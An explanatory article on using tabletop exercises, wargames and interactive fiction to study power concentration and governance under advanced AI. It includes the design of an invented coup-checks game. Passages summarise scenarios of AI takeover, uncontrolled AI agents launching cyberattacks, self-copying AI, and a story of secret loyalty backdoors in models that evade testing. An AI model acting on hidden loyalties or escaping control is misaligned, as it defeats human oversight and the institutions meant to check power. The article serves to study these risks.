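# Interactive Games and Fiction as Tools for Exploring Power and Governance under Advanced AI

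## What these games and stories are, and where they came from

Interactive games and fiction about advanced AI let people try out decisions in an imagined future with very capable AI systems. A player might take the role of the President of the United States or the head of an AI company, decide what that person would do, and deal with the result on the next turn. Researchers, government analysts, teachers and writers use these works to explore who would hold power in that future and whether courts, agencies and treaties would still work. Most of the AI examples date from after 2017, but the methods behind them are about two centuries old.

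In this field, a "game" is any exercise or work in which people make choices within rules and see the consequences. It need not have a winner.

### The forms a game can take

A tabletop exercise is a discussion, usually a few hours long, in which players take roles and respond to a developing situation. A facilitator runs the session and usually decides what the players' actions lead to. Emergency teams use these exercises to talk through who would do what in a disaster, as the EA Forum's *Tabletop exercises* explains. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises about AI held at RAND, an American nonprofit that does policy research. In each two-hour session, ten to sixteen people play the senior officials who advise the President on national security. They first respond to a huge cyberattack that nobody can trace, and about a week later in game time they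 learn that AI agents outside anyone's control are behind it. At both stages they have to recommend a response to the President.

Free role-play is looser. In the early games described in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020), players chose their own roles and could attempt anything that time and imagination allowed. The facilitator decided what happened, sometimes using a random number generator. Practitioners call this adjudication, and in a free game it depends heavily on the facilitator's own view of how the world works. In one game, three players led the United States, China and the European Union. The story ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a mostly contented public living on social services such as a basic income, and press reports that somebody had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI able to do any intellectual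 task a person can. Most such games, including this one, end with a debrief, in which the facilitator reveals the hidden facts and the players discuss what happened and why.

In a rule-based strategy game, the designer decides much of this beforehand. The same team later built a version for eight players, two each for the American government, the Chinese government, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Tencent. Research follows a technology tree, a chart showing which inventions must come before others, and dice rolls determine whether a project succeeds. Players have somewhat less freedom, but sessions are similar enough for the designers to see patterns.

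These labels overlap more than they should. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) classes that rule-based game as a tabletop exercise and discusses it alongside wargames. The word "wargame" covers any game of conflict or competition between human decision-makers, military or not. What the players may do and who decides the result are safer guides to the kind of game than its label.

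A branching narrative is a story whose course depends on choices the reader makes at set points. The author writes every outcome in advance, so the reader can only choose among existing paths. *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the near future of AI, is about as simple as the form allows, with only one fork. According to *Our first project*, an announcement by the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, one branch ends in AI takeover and the other in a sort of utopia. The AI Futures Project explains that the writers finished the grim ending first, then wrote a more hopeful one from roughly the same premises.

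In a computer game, software does the facilitator's work. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, a recruiting post, describes the AI Futures Project's plan for an online version of its tabletop exercise. Language models could play the other characters, and the project hopes that millions of people will eventually try it. A reader replied with a link to *Rehearsing the future*, which presents a broadly similar single-player exercise.

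### What does not count as a game here

Game theory is the mathematics of strategic choice and has little in common with these games beyond the word "game". The analyst lists the players, their options and the payoffs from each combination of choices, then calculates what ideal players would do, given what each expects of the others. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) describes models of this kind.

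Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, applies the method to an AI race between the United States and China, in which each side speeds up for fear that the other will get there first. He begins with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that each country gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage each other, while a country that sabotages a cooperative rival gets 4 and leaves the rival with 0. Sabotage gives a country 4 instead of 3 if its rival cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival sabotages. Both therefore choose sabotage and get 1 each, though cooperation would have given them 3. This outcome is an equilibrium because neither side gains by changing course alone. Root then adds sudden "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the contest less stable. Conditions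 for cooperation appear only when he adds dangers that both sides share, such as AI that escapes control. In another model from RAND, the incentive to accelerate similarly persists until the rivals can coordinate, based on common knowledge of the risks.

No people make choices in those models. The results follow from the payoffs, so anyone who doubts the payoffs can doubt the results. In a played game, nobody has to write the payoffs down. Players bring their own, misread each other, and propose actions that nobody had listed. Schwabe (1994) writes in *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming* that gaming "is not a solution method" and that a good game produces understanding. If players end up sabotaging each other, we learn how that group behaved on that day, whereas the sabotage in Root's model follows from his assumptions.

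A written scenario describes a possible future, and its author decides what everybody in it does. *AI 2027* is mostly a written scenario, except for its single fork. Scenarios and games also influence each other. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of people informed the writing of *AI 2027*, and the exercise on that page starts from April 2027 in the story.

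### Power, governance and why AI raises the question

In these works, power is the ability to make decisions that bind other people, whether through force, money, law or control of a technology they depend on. Governance is the institutions, rules and habits through which people make, check and undo such decisions. Power becomes more concentrated when fewer people or organisations can make these decisions and fewer can stop them. Electing a new president need not concentrate power, but a president who finds a way to ignore the courts concentrates it even if every judge stays in office.

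Advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most work that matters for wealth, security and research, could bring about that kind of shift. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a research report on how a small group might seize a state, sets out the argument in detail. It begins with the fact that rulers have long needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policy, and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, and reluctance to obey illegal or unethical orders has been an important check on power throughout history. If AI systems could do all this work, rulers would no longer need to win anyone over, and a general strike would achieve little.

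Forethought estimates that by 2030 a single AI project could run 1 to 10 billion copies of a human-equivalent system. Each copy could work every hour of the year, about five times a person's working hours, so together they could do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the systems would by then use computation as efficiently as the human brain does.

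This workforce might answer to only a few organisations, because few build the most capable systems. As of April 2025, according to Forethought, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Cost may reduce their number further. Forethought cites an estimate that by the start of 2027 the largest training run, the computation that produces a model, will cost more than a billion dollars, and data centres could cost hundreds of billions. Once a company has paid for all this, serving one more customer is cheap, and industries with that cost structure tend towards monopoly. The first company to have AI that speeds up AI research could also pull far ahead of the rest. Alternatively, a government worried about spies and terrorists might merge the companies' work into one national project.

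Power could also become concentrated within the leading project. Many employees use the strongest models because they need them for their research. If AI systems take over that research and security rules restrict access to the strongest models, only a handful of executives or officials may still be able to use them. They could have AI systems built to obey them openly, or to obey them secretly while appearing to serve the institution.

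Forethought illustrates this with a short story. In 2030 the American government puts all its frontier AI work under Dr Nathan Reeves. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears what the Pentagon will do with the technology, so he has those systems build a hidden loyalty to himself into every later model, including those used in tanks and drones, and tests fail to find it. When the President moves to escalate a foreign conflict, combat robots surround the White House.

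Forethought concedes that AI systems won't be slavishly loyal by default, that armies will be cautious about automation, and that the danger is much lower where several projects are equally strong. The capabilities it describes were also far beyond anything that existed when the report came out. The claim that rulers need people seems the best supported, since it rests on a long historical record. The claim that the number of competitors will shrink is weaker. High costs reduce that number only if investors won't back latecomers, and a lead lasts only while rivals can't copy or steal it. (The AI Futures Project's exercise opens with China having already stolen the leading American model.) Power can also be concentrated to different degrees. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* predicts that if people keep AI under control, power will pass by default to a double-digit number of technology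 magnates and American officials, who will be too divided to form a crushing dictatorship.

Much of the Reeves story depends on what other people let him do. Somebody gave him broad authority, and somebody accepted his systems for the army. An author can write that these people agreed, but in a game, a person plays the Pentagon official and may refuse.

### From the Prussian army to Shell

Military officers were the first to make serious use of that difference. In 1812 a Prussian nobleman, George Leopold von Reisswitz, presented his king with a wargame built into a cabinet. His son adapted it for army use, with accurate maps, dice and tables of losses. He also added an impartial officer, the forerunner of today's facilitator, who took the players' written orders, moved the pieces and hid from each side whatever its troops could not see. In 1824 the king ordered a set for every regiment.

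This was the rigid form, and its rules mostly got longer over the following decades. By the 1870s one officer was complaining that the calculations slowed play and that few of his colleagues would learn them. Worse, the tables restricted the person in the room who knew most about war. In 1876 General Julius von Verdy du Vernois proposed dropping the rules and letting that person decide everything. Professional soldiers came to prefer this free form. The best-known AI game later moved the other way, from free play to rules, for a rather similar reason. The Prussians had too few officers willing to master the rulebook, and the makers of the AI game found that written rules let less expert people run it, as CSER's *Intelligence Rising* recounts.

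These games began to include politics in the twentieth century. In the 1930s, German officers played games with a political side, including one about how to deal with Poland without provoking France. A more direct ancestor is political gaming, a procedure for studying foreign affairs developed by social scientists at RAND in the United States. Goldhamer and Speier (1959), in *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, looked back on five years of this work. They valued the procedure as a way to teach, to test a strategy before it was used, and to find problems that needed research. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran similar exercises in 1958 and 1960. Doubts about the method soon followed, and Shubik and Brewer (1971), in *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming*, set out the objections to each form. Critics of free games objected that nobody could repeat them or get tangible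 research results from them. Rigid games left no room for an option the designer had not thought of. Shubik and Brewer proposed a one-person computer game with only partly fixed rules.

Written scenarios have a separate history that also includes RAND, where Herman Kahn pioneered scenario analysis in the 1960s. The method is a form of foresight, which means thinking through several possible futures to prepare for them, rather than forecasting which one will happen. The oil company Shell made it famous. Gruetzemacher and colleagues repeat the usual account, in which scenario planning helped Shell do much better than its competitors in the 1973 oil crisis. After Prussia beat France in 1870 and 1871, admirers of the Prussian wargame similarly credited it with helping Prussia win, and other armies hurried to copy it. Both accounts may be true, but each rests on one success in which the method's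 effect can't be separated from that of everything else the winner was doing well.

### Three exercises about advanced AI

Intelligence Rising is the oldest of the three main exercises. Gruetzemacher and colleagues trace it to July 2017, when Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute tried out a free-form role-play with Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher reworked it over the next two years, and in September 2019 a larger group produced the first structured version in Oxford. Other accounts date its development later, CSER from 2018 and Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) from 2019. A charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, has looked after the game since 2022.

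The AI Futures Project made the second game. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI, runs the project. It has not published a date for its first session, but more than a dozen sessions took place before *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, and the project has since reported over 30. Other groups now host the game too. The *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance offers a later version that begins in January 2028 instead of April 2027.

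The cyberattack exercise above is from the "Day After" AGI series by RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence. Its format comes from an older RAND method, also called "Day After." In October 2025, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) published results from one of the series' scenarios in another *Infinite Potential* report. The centre has run hundreds of these simulations, according to its page on the "Day After" AGI Games.

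## Choosing the question and the kind of game

Exercises like these take up a lot of busy people's time, so the first thing to settle is whether the question needs players. Many questions don't. In *The Wargaming Guild*, a master's thesis about wargame designers, Judge (2019) imagines a sponsor who wants a game to show whether the United States would win a third crisis over Taiwan. A game might suggest how the fighting could go, but the outcome depends on too many human decisions for a game to predict the winner. Judge also rules out questions about how many targets a weapon destroys, because models and simulations handle those better. "How much will the largest AI training run cost in 2028?" is a similar question, and people playing chief executives won't improve on a spreadsheet's estimate.

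### When a game is worth running

Avin and colleagues list five conditions that make role-play suitable. Three come from Parson, who recommends role-play where the stakes justify the expense and the problem is too complicated for standard ways of analysing decisions. The other two come from Armstrong, who compared forecasting methods.

Parson first requires that the outcome depend on how several decision-makers respond to each other. Suppose three AI companies promise to pause training. Each will keep the promise only while it believes the others are keeping it, so a game could be useful. The accuracy of a chatbot's legal advice doesn't depend on such responses and can be checked by testing the chatbot.

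The options must also be unclear. If a government orders a company to hand over its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), the company might sue, comply slowly, move its staff abroad or respond in a way that lawyers haven't anticipated. By contrast, a regulator choosing between two size limits for licensing already knows its options and can count how many companies each limit would cover.

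Parson's remaining condition is that many complex organisations may have to work together. If an AI system copied itself onto servers in several countries, its developer, the owners of the servers, the police and several intelligence agencies would all have to act, and it is unclear who would be in charge. A company changing its own rules about which employees may use a model can settle the matter in a meeting and doesn't need a game.

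Armstrong adds large change and conflict. When little is changing, forecasters can extrapolate from the past, for example to estimate an AI regulator's budget for next year. They have no such past to draw on when asking how a parliament would oversee a ministry in which AI systems do most of the work. Conflict matters because opponents force each other to be inventive. A government and two companies that all need the same scarce chips will probably come up with moves the designer didn't expect.

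The conflict condition looks too strict, though. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, describe HAIWIRE, a tabletop exercise in which a group draws a random AI accident and works out a response. In one scenario, a company's chess robot has fractured a child's finger, and the company's employees are then furious to learn of it online. The players aren't opponents, but they still have plenty to work out. Conflict is more a reason to expect surprises than a requirement for using a game. Interaction matters most, because without it the same people could fill in a questionnaire instead.

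### Matching the game to the question

A question that passes these tests can still lead to very different games. Ellie Bartels, who now co-directs RAND's Center for Gaming, divided policy games into four types in her dissertation, *Building Better Games for National Security Policy Analysis* (2020). According to Hogan and Brennen, the types differ in whether they aim to understand a problem or address it, and in whether research into the problem is at an early or mature stage. Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise the types and point out that all four involve collecting data. Which data to collect depends on what the sponsor wants to be able to claim afterwards.

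Suppose a government is considering a law that would require inspectors to examine the most capable AI systems before release. If officials don't yet know what effects the law would have, they could run a system exploration game, in which experts act out their own understanding of a problem and how it might develop. Here, the experts would play out how companies, inspectors and foreign rivals might respond in the law's first year. The officials want to learn what the experts believe about cause and effect, so the note-takers have to record the players' reasons as well as their moves, and especially any disagreements.

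Once the officials have a theory, they can use an alternative conditions game to see how different circumstances change people's decisions. For example, they could test whether companies hide more from inspectors when a foreign rival is six months behind than when it is two years behind. They would need to run at least two versions of the game that differ only in how far behind the rival is, and keep the same record of each company's disclosures in both.

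An innovation game is for finding options outside current practice, such as ways for inspectors to examine a model without the company giving them a copy. The note-takers should record every proposal, including those the group rejected. The designers should list the known options before play, because otherwise nobody can tell which ideas were new.

In an evaluation game, somebody judges the players' actions against a standard. For example, the game might test whether officials who follow the inspectorate's draft plan can take a dangerous model off the market within 72 hours. The designers have to set that limit before play, because if they chose it afterwards they could pass or fail whomever they liked. They also need a timed log of what the players did.

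In *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (War on the Rocks, 2016), Bartels told sponsors that broad questions tend to produce areas for further study, while focused ones more often produce specific hypotheses. A sponsor who asks "How should we govern advanced AI?" will get a list of topics. The question about hiding things from inspectors could lead to a claim specific enough to check later, perhaps against the records of real inspections. In *When the world's at stake*, also in War on the Rocks, Bartels advised designers and sponsors to plan how a game will connect with other research before they run it.

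### What each form costs and what it can show

The type of game limits the choice of form, and the budget usually limits it further. Gruetzemacher and colleagues compare one-decision games, tabletop exercises and multi-day wargames, mainly by the time and staff they need. Branching stories and computer games differ because nearly all the work comes before anyone plays.

| Form | Playing time | Preparation and staff | Players | What it can show |
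|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-decision game | One to two hours | Least preparation; a facilitator with a prompt and questions | Flexible; works well online | What people would choose at one moment, and why |
| Tabletop exercise | Usually a few hours | Moderate preparation; often a single facilitator | Often 8 to 16 | How actors respond to each other over several turns |
| Multi-day wargame | Days, sometimes over a week | Months to a year or more; many facilitators and note-takers | Tens to hundreds in the largest military games | Complicated interactions in detail |
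| Branching narrative | Minutes to hours | Writing every path; no staff during play | One at a time, any number in total | Which of the author's options readers choose |
| Computer game | Minutes to many hours | Programming and testing; usually no facilitator | One to millions | How people act under fixed rules, over many plays |

In a one-decision game, the facilitator describes a situation and asks players what they would do and why. Usually nobody has to rule on the result, because the decision is only used for discussion. This makes the game quick, but players never have to deal with a response to their decision. For example, a judge can say she would block a government order without finding out what she would do if the government ignored her.

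A tabletop exercise lets players respond to one another, and it need not take long. A small group can finish HAIWIRE in about twenty minutes, and Bontoux, Sweeney and colleagues (2019) describe a three-hour European Commission foresight game for policymakers. Intelligence Rising takes longer, with facilitators running 43 games over almost 200 hours, or about four and a half hours each, usually with 8 to 12 players.

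Longer games leave time for consequences to build up. *Utopia or Oblivion?* (Gartenstein-Ross and Urban, 2023) describes a game that ran from 25 March to 10 April 2021 for the Canadian defence department and Johns Hopkins University. Its scenario began in 2026 and jumped to 2036 halfway through, so the teams had to deal with the results of their earlier decisions. A designer could fit a similar jump into an afternoon game, with less detail before and after it. The largest military wargames involve tens to hundreds of people, according to *AI and Wargaming* (2020), but few questions about AI governance are yet precise enough to justify a game of that size.

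Once a branching story or computer game is made, each extra player costs almost nothing, but players can't discover a legal manoeuvre that its makers didn't know about. *Politics in Games* (2024) lists many computer games about government, including Suzerain, in which the player makes political decisions as a president.

Language models may ease this trade-off between freedom and cost. Hogan and Brennen built Snow Globe, a program in which models play the characters and decide the results of their actions. It completed a game of HAIWIRE in under a minute. They also ran a crisis between two invented countries 20 times for each of three combinations of leaders. Armed conflict broke out in 1 game when both leaders were told to avoid war under any circumstances, in 4 when one of them would accept war to reach a national goal, and in 14 when both would. No human group could repeat a game so cheaply.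 But Hogan and Brennen warn against trusting the exact frequencies, and the result mainly shows that the models followed their instructions. For now, the method seems most useful for finding problems in a draft game before people play it.

### One event for everything

Games usually fail because their sponsors want them to do too much. A sponsor may hope to persuade important guests that AI is dangerous, teach them how policy works and publish findings about how they behaved, all in one afternoon. The notes to a Zencastr podcast with Bartels advise designers to decide at the start whether a game is meant to teach, give players an experience or produce analysis. The choice affects how the game should be run. A facilitator who is teaching will stop to explain a player's mistake, but one doing research should leave it alone because the mistake may be the finding. A sponsor who wants to persuade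 would prefer an ending known in advance.

Rubel (2019), in *Wargaming for Innovation*, warns that a game designed to validate the leadership's favourite idea will do so whether the idea is good or bad. Suppose a ministry wants a new AI agency and writes a crisis that only such an agency could solve. The players recommend the agency, and the ministry reports this as a finding, even though its scenario had determined the answer in advance.

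Even with a single aim, designers have to compromise. *Wargames as Data* (2023) describes a tension among realism, player engagement and usefulness for analysis. For example, if a game puts ten realistic pressures on a president, analysts can't tell which one changed the decision, but removing nine of them may make players behave unlike any real president.

Intelligence Rising illustrates a milder problem. It is mainly a teaching game, and its makers later reviewed those 43 sessions for strategic lessons. Facilitators had filled in the record form for only 17 of them. For the rest, they had to rely on memory and on reports they had written for some clients. A team that wanted findings from the start would have put someone in charge of the notes. Sponsors with several aims can still pursue them at separate events, for example by running an exploratory game with experts first, then building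 a classroom game from what they learn.

### What "No Man's Land" can answer

*No Man's Land*, a game from the venture capital firm Lux Capital, appears at first to be about power. A television comedian, Chuck Branner, wins the American presidency by promising to replace every federal employee with AI and then to fire himself. Five of the eight players run AI companies, including one that concentrates on defence work and another that promotes open-source software. The other three are a congressional liaison, the budget director and a defence official. Danny Crichton designed the game for a February 2024 gathering of senior officers, elected representatives, technology executives and policymakers, with the comedian Jared Logan playing the President.

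Lux Capital's game has a teaching aim. The firm lists the trade-offs that players must balance, such as productivity against employment, and expects everyone to leave with a framework for thinking about them. The game could also support some analysis. If somebody recorded the offers and the reasons for them, a careful observer might learn how companies bargain with a customer that is dismantling itself. Lux Capital's description mentions no such record and reports no findings. Crichton credits the firm's team and start-up founders with informing the game's economy, which should help the game represent how companies raise money but not how officials refuse orders.

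The game is a poor way to find out whether anyone could stop Branner. It starts from his plan, and no one plays a judge who could declare the dismissals illegal, a foreign leader, or an employee who loses their job. The President does face some resistance from the congressional liaison, who wants to restore Congress's power. But even if he got his way in ten sessions out of ten, we would not learn whether the courts could have stopped him.

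Crichton remarks that DOGE, Elon Musk's project to shrink the American government, arrived a year later with the same aim. Even if one accepts the comparison, the similarity comes from the author's premise, not from anything the players did.

### The example game

A small invented game, called the example game here, can include the missing judge. Its question is which checks still work when a government tries to take control of the leading AI company. A check is anything people outside the government's inner circle can use to stop, delay or change the takeover, such as a court order, a vote in the legislature or a mass resignation at the company. A check works if it forces the government to change its plan.

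The question meets all five conditions. The company's engineers may resist only if they expect the courts to protect them, and a court may hesitate if it expects the government to ignore its orders. Nobody has a complete list of what either side could try. Resistance would probably require several institutions to cooperate, the change would be large, and the conflict is obvious. In Bartels's scheme, the example game begins as system exploration, because its designers don't yet know which checks matter. If the courts keep deciding the outcome, the designers can next run an alternative conditions game, with a fast court in one version and a slow one in the other.

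A tabletop exercise suits this question best. The invented version has eight players, a facilitator and a note-taker. It lasts three and a half hours, with a half-hour briefing, four half-hour turns and an hour's debrief. A one-decision game would be cheaper, but it would stop at the judge's order, and the designers need to see whether the government obeys. The author of a branching story or computer game would have to decide which checks hold, which would answer the question before anyone played. A multi-day wargame could include more ministries and foreign governments, but it would take a year to prepare, which makes little sense before anyone knows which of them matter.

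The roles and the opening situation stay the same in every session, but players may attempt anything. The fixed parts make sessions easier to compare, as they did in the rule-based game by Avin and colleagues. Players still need freedom to act because the most important check may be one the designers haven't thought of. The game is also short enough to repeat. In the US Army War College's War Room, a designer from the research organisation CNA recommends quick games because several plays give you several sets of decisions to compare. Five sessions of the example game would take 40 players and 17.5 hours, though five sessions can't prove much by themselves.

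As in other free games, the main weakness is how much depends on the facilitator, who decides whether soldiers obey or engineers resign. The results also depend on what the players know. Avin and colleagues found that many players had some idea of what an American president cares about and can do, but knew less about technology chief executives and the heads of AI laboratories. A player who doesn't know what a company's board can do won't call on it, and a careless note-taker will then record that this check failed. The record sheet therefore needs separate columns for checks that failed and checks that nobody tried.

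## Modelling institutions and the distribution of power

In a game, judges, staff, voters and rival companies can stop a takeover only if somebody plays them or the rules give their actions an effect. Designers therefore determine much of the distribution of power before anyone plays, when they decide which roles to include, what each player owns, what the law allows, who can block whom, and whether people inside an organisation can disagree.

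### Who gets a seat

In RAND's "Day After" exercises, everyone plays a senior American security official. This suits a question about what the American government would recommend. But company bosses and foreign leaders exist only in the scenario, so no player can refuse anything on their behalf.

Avin and colleagues started with many kinds of actors, trying health officials, diplomats, makers of weapons and robots, academics, advocacy groups, the European Union and the United Nations in about 30 free-form games. For the structured game, they narrowed the roles to two states and two technology companies. Intelligence Rising still has four such teams, usually with two or three people in each.

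The AI Futures Project's exercise has a more varied set of roles. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a session with about a dozen people, including a President, his chief of staff, and one man who played the entire "AI safety ecosystem", meaning the people who work on preventing harm from AI. One player can't easily represent the disagreements within that community, so the other players face a more united group than they would in life. Larger casts avoid this problem but are harder to organise. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* was written by a designer who attended a preview of D. Scott Phoenix's *The Endgame*, a live role-play for about 40 people.

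An actor deserves a seat when the question depends on their decision and the designer can't predict it. If the designer is sure what a foreign government would do, a line in the briefing is enough. In the example game, the eight seats go to the president, the defence minister, the leader of the legislature, a judge, the chief executive of the leading AI company, a representative of that company's engineers, the chief executive of the second-largest company, and a trade union leader. The facilitator handles everyone else, including a foreign rival.

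### What each player owns

Each team in Intelligence Rising has scores for soft power, hard power, cyber power and budget. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a briefing for players, lists their uses. Hard power is for military action, soft power for shaping public opinion, attracting talent and making laws, and cyber power for hacking or defending against it. The budget buys staff and strengthens the other scores. A team can also raise its scores by developing AI. Automated propaganda adds a point of soft power, for example, and a product that continues a user's text adds a point to the budget.

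The common scale lets a facilitator compare a company with a superpower, but it hides differences in where their power comes from. Tencent's soft power comes from its customers, while the American government's comes partly from its allies, so a scandal that destroyed one might not affect the other.

Scores also affect what players want. A team wins Intelligence Rising if one of its powers stays three points above the next highest for a full turn, or if it safely develops transformative AI. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero or anyone develops such AI without enough safety. A team that builds unmatched cyber power is therefore following its briefing, and its behaviour is weak evidence that leaders naturally seek dominance.

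Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, wrote more specific aims for its own simulation. The leading AI company has to stay ahead, ship products, avoid building something it can't control, and avoid being nationalised. The American government has to keep its lead and stop anyone else, including American AI companies, from gaining unchecked power. These aims create a good conflict between company and state, but none of them requires the government to limit its own power. A designer interested in checks on government power could give some officials a private aim to keep their institution independent.

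A game's choice of scarce resource also goes out of date. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that the first structured game used research talent as the scarce input because in 2019 the best researchers were clustering at DeepMind. Compute (the processing power needed to train and run AI) has since become a dominant reason a few companies lead.

The AI Futures Project's exercise represents power as shares of the world's compute. During one session, the AI systems in OpenAI's data centres grew from about 20 percent of all AI systems to slightly more than half. The five largest groups of systems controlled roughly 90 percent of the world's compute, money and access to powerful people.

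Shares of compute at one moment can still mislead because they leave out who controls new supply. In the same session, missile strikes destroyed data centres that held much of the world's compute, and Taiwan, the largest source of new chips, suddenly became more important. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world has 100 units of compute and Taiwan adds 3 a month, or 3 percent of the stock. If strikes destroy 70 units, the same monthly production is 10 percent of what remains. Role sheets should therefore list both who owns existing machines and who controls new supply.

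### Measuring concentration

In the example game, the leading company has 40 percent of the world's compute, the second company 25, a foreign state's project 20, a third company 10 and a group of universities 5. To measure how concentrated this is, the designers square each share and add the results. Economists call the total the Herfindahl-Hirschman index:

0.40² + 0.25² + 0.20² + 0.10² + 0.05² = 0.275

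Dividing 1 by the index converts it to an equivalent number of equal actors, which is easier to picture. Four actors with a quarter each would score 0.25, and 1 divided by 0.25 is 4. A score of 0.275 corresponds to about 3.6 equal actors. If the government merges the two largest companies, the new company has 65 percent of the compute, the index rises to 0.475, and the equivalent number falls to 2.1.

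Suppose the government seizes the leading company and leaves the second one alone. The index stays at 0.275, because the 40 percent share has only changed owner. Yet the people who command the army now also control the strongest AI, which is the event the example game is about. The index is useful for tracking mergers, but it would be a poor score for concentration of power in the game.

### What the law allows and who can block it

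Each team in Intelligence Rising takes two policy actions per turn and can attempt almost anything with them. The limit represents a leader's limited attention, since a president who spends the turn on a trade dispute has less time for an AI company. All teams commit to their actions before learning what the others have chosen, and at least one of the two must be public. The American team also faces an election every two turns, and an attempt to nationalise a company has to pass extra checks.

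Even so, Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that facilitators differed in how they resolved nationalisation. This variation matters little in a general game about AI, but it would make sessions of the example game impossible to compare. Its designers therefore have to write down who must agree to a seizure and what happens if they don't agree.

Contrary Research's role sheet for a government lists both powers and limits. The American team can tighten or loosen controls on chip exports and impose rules on domestic AI companies, though Contrary Research warns that enforcement is hard. Players are also told that a presidential election is 18 months away, so unpopular decisions may be politically damaging. The force of such a limit depends on how much time the game's story covers. A session of the AI Futures Project's exercise started about nine months before superintelligence, AI far more capable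 than any person. In a story that short, an election 18 months away would never arrive, and voters would affect the outcome only if the President worried about them in advance.

The example game covers a year with no election, in turns of three months. A court ruling takes effect one turn after somebody brings the case, and a new law takes effect two turns after the legislature's leader proposes it. The rules also separate unlawful actions from impossible ones. The president can order soldiers into a data centre without legal authority, because prohibiting the order would prevent anyone from finding out whether the soldiers would obey.

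| Seat in the example game | Main resource | Lawful powers | What the player can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | Command of the state | Offer to buy a company; issue emergency orders | A new law, unless the legislature overrides the veto |
| Defence minister | Military contracts | Choose the army's AI suppliers | Orders to the army, by refusing to pass them on |
| Leader of the legislature | Votes | Hold hearings; propose laws | Government use of AI, once a law takes effect |
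| Judge | Legal authority | Rule on cases that others bring | An unlawful order, if officials obey the ruling |
| Chief executive, leading company | 40% of compute | Decide who may use the best model; sue the government | A sale, through votes on the board |
| Engineers' representative | Skilled labour | Resign; testify to the legislature | Changes to a model that still require human staff |
| Chief executive, second company | 25% of compute | Hire engineers who resign; inspect the leader's models by invitation or court order | A merger of the two companies, by refusing to sell |
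| Trade union leader | Members' support | Call a strike | Work that people still do |

The player acting as judge can't start a case. If the company's chief executive decides that suing the president is too risky, the court can't act unless someone else brings a case. Real courts have the same weakness, and players wouldn't see it if the judge could intervene at will.

### Power inside an organisation

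When a single player controls a whole company, no one inside it can refuse the chief executive. Avin and colleagues made such refusals possible by splitting each organisation between two officers. In their game, the American government has a president and a secretary of defense, and each company has a chief executive and a head of its AI laboratory. Players received separate sheets for the organisation and for the character. A designer could use the character sheet to give the laboratory head a reason to disagree, such as a promise to her staff that they would never build weapons.

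Power struggles within an institution can decide who controls its resources. During one at an American AI company in the AI Futures Project's exercise, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and who was writing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any request. The player in charge of the AI also had systems with different prompts come into conflict. The company owned the compute on paper, but whoever wrote the prompt controlled how it was used, as long as the people in the building let the machines run.

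Formal vote counts can be just as misleading. In the example game, the leading company's chief executive has 50 votes on the board, an investor has 49 and a staff trust has 1. A sale to the government needs 51 votes. The investor appears almost as powerful as the chief executive, and the trust appears irrelevant.

The Banzhaf index tests this by counting how often each voter is decisive, meaning that a winning group would lose without them. Three groups can approve the sale:

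- The chief executive and the investor have 99 votes, and both are decisive.
- The chief executive and the trust have 51 votes, and both are decisive.
- All three together have 100 votes, and only the chief executive is decisive, because either of the others could leave without changing the result.

The chief executive is decisive three times and the others once each, so the index is 3:1:1. The trust's single vote gives it as much power as the investor's 49. A president who wants to buy the company must win over the chief executive and either of the other two. Opponents can stop the sale by winning over the chief executive alone, or both the investor and the trust.

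If the chief executive then buys one vote from the investor, the board has 51, 48 and 1. He can now sell the company by himself, and neither of the others is ever decisive, but the sum of squared shares rises only from 0.4902 to 0.4906. The Banzhaf index also has limits. It treats every combination of voters as equally likely, even if the chief executive and the staff trust are unlikely to vote together. It also assumes that everyone accepts the result, though a president backed by soldiers may ignore the board's vote.

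### Turning routes to a coup into rules

Designers can turn Forethought's argument that AI could let rulers do without people into a game rule by specifying whose cooperation a ruler needs. In the example game, an unlawful seizure of power requires at least three of five bodies to obey: the army, the police, the prosecutors, the tax office and the guards at the data centres. Requiring only part of the state is realistic because, as Forethought points out, coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

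Suppose each body with human staff has a 50 percent chance of obeying the president's order, and the chance falls to 20 percent after a court declares the order illegal. Each turn, the president may replace the staff of one body with AI systems that always obey him. The table shows his chance of success if the human bodies decide independently.

| Bodies with loyal AI staff | No court ruling | After a ruling against the president |
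|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6% |
| 1 | 69% | 18% |
| 2 | 88% | 49% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% |

The court is a strong check at the start and useless by the last row, although its legal authority never changes. It works by giving people a reason to refuse the president, who by then no longer needs their cooperation.

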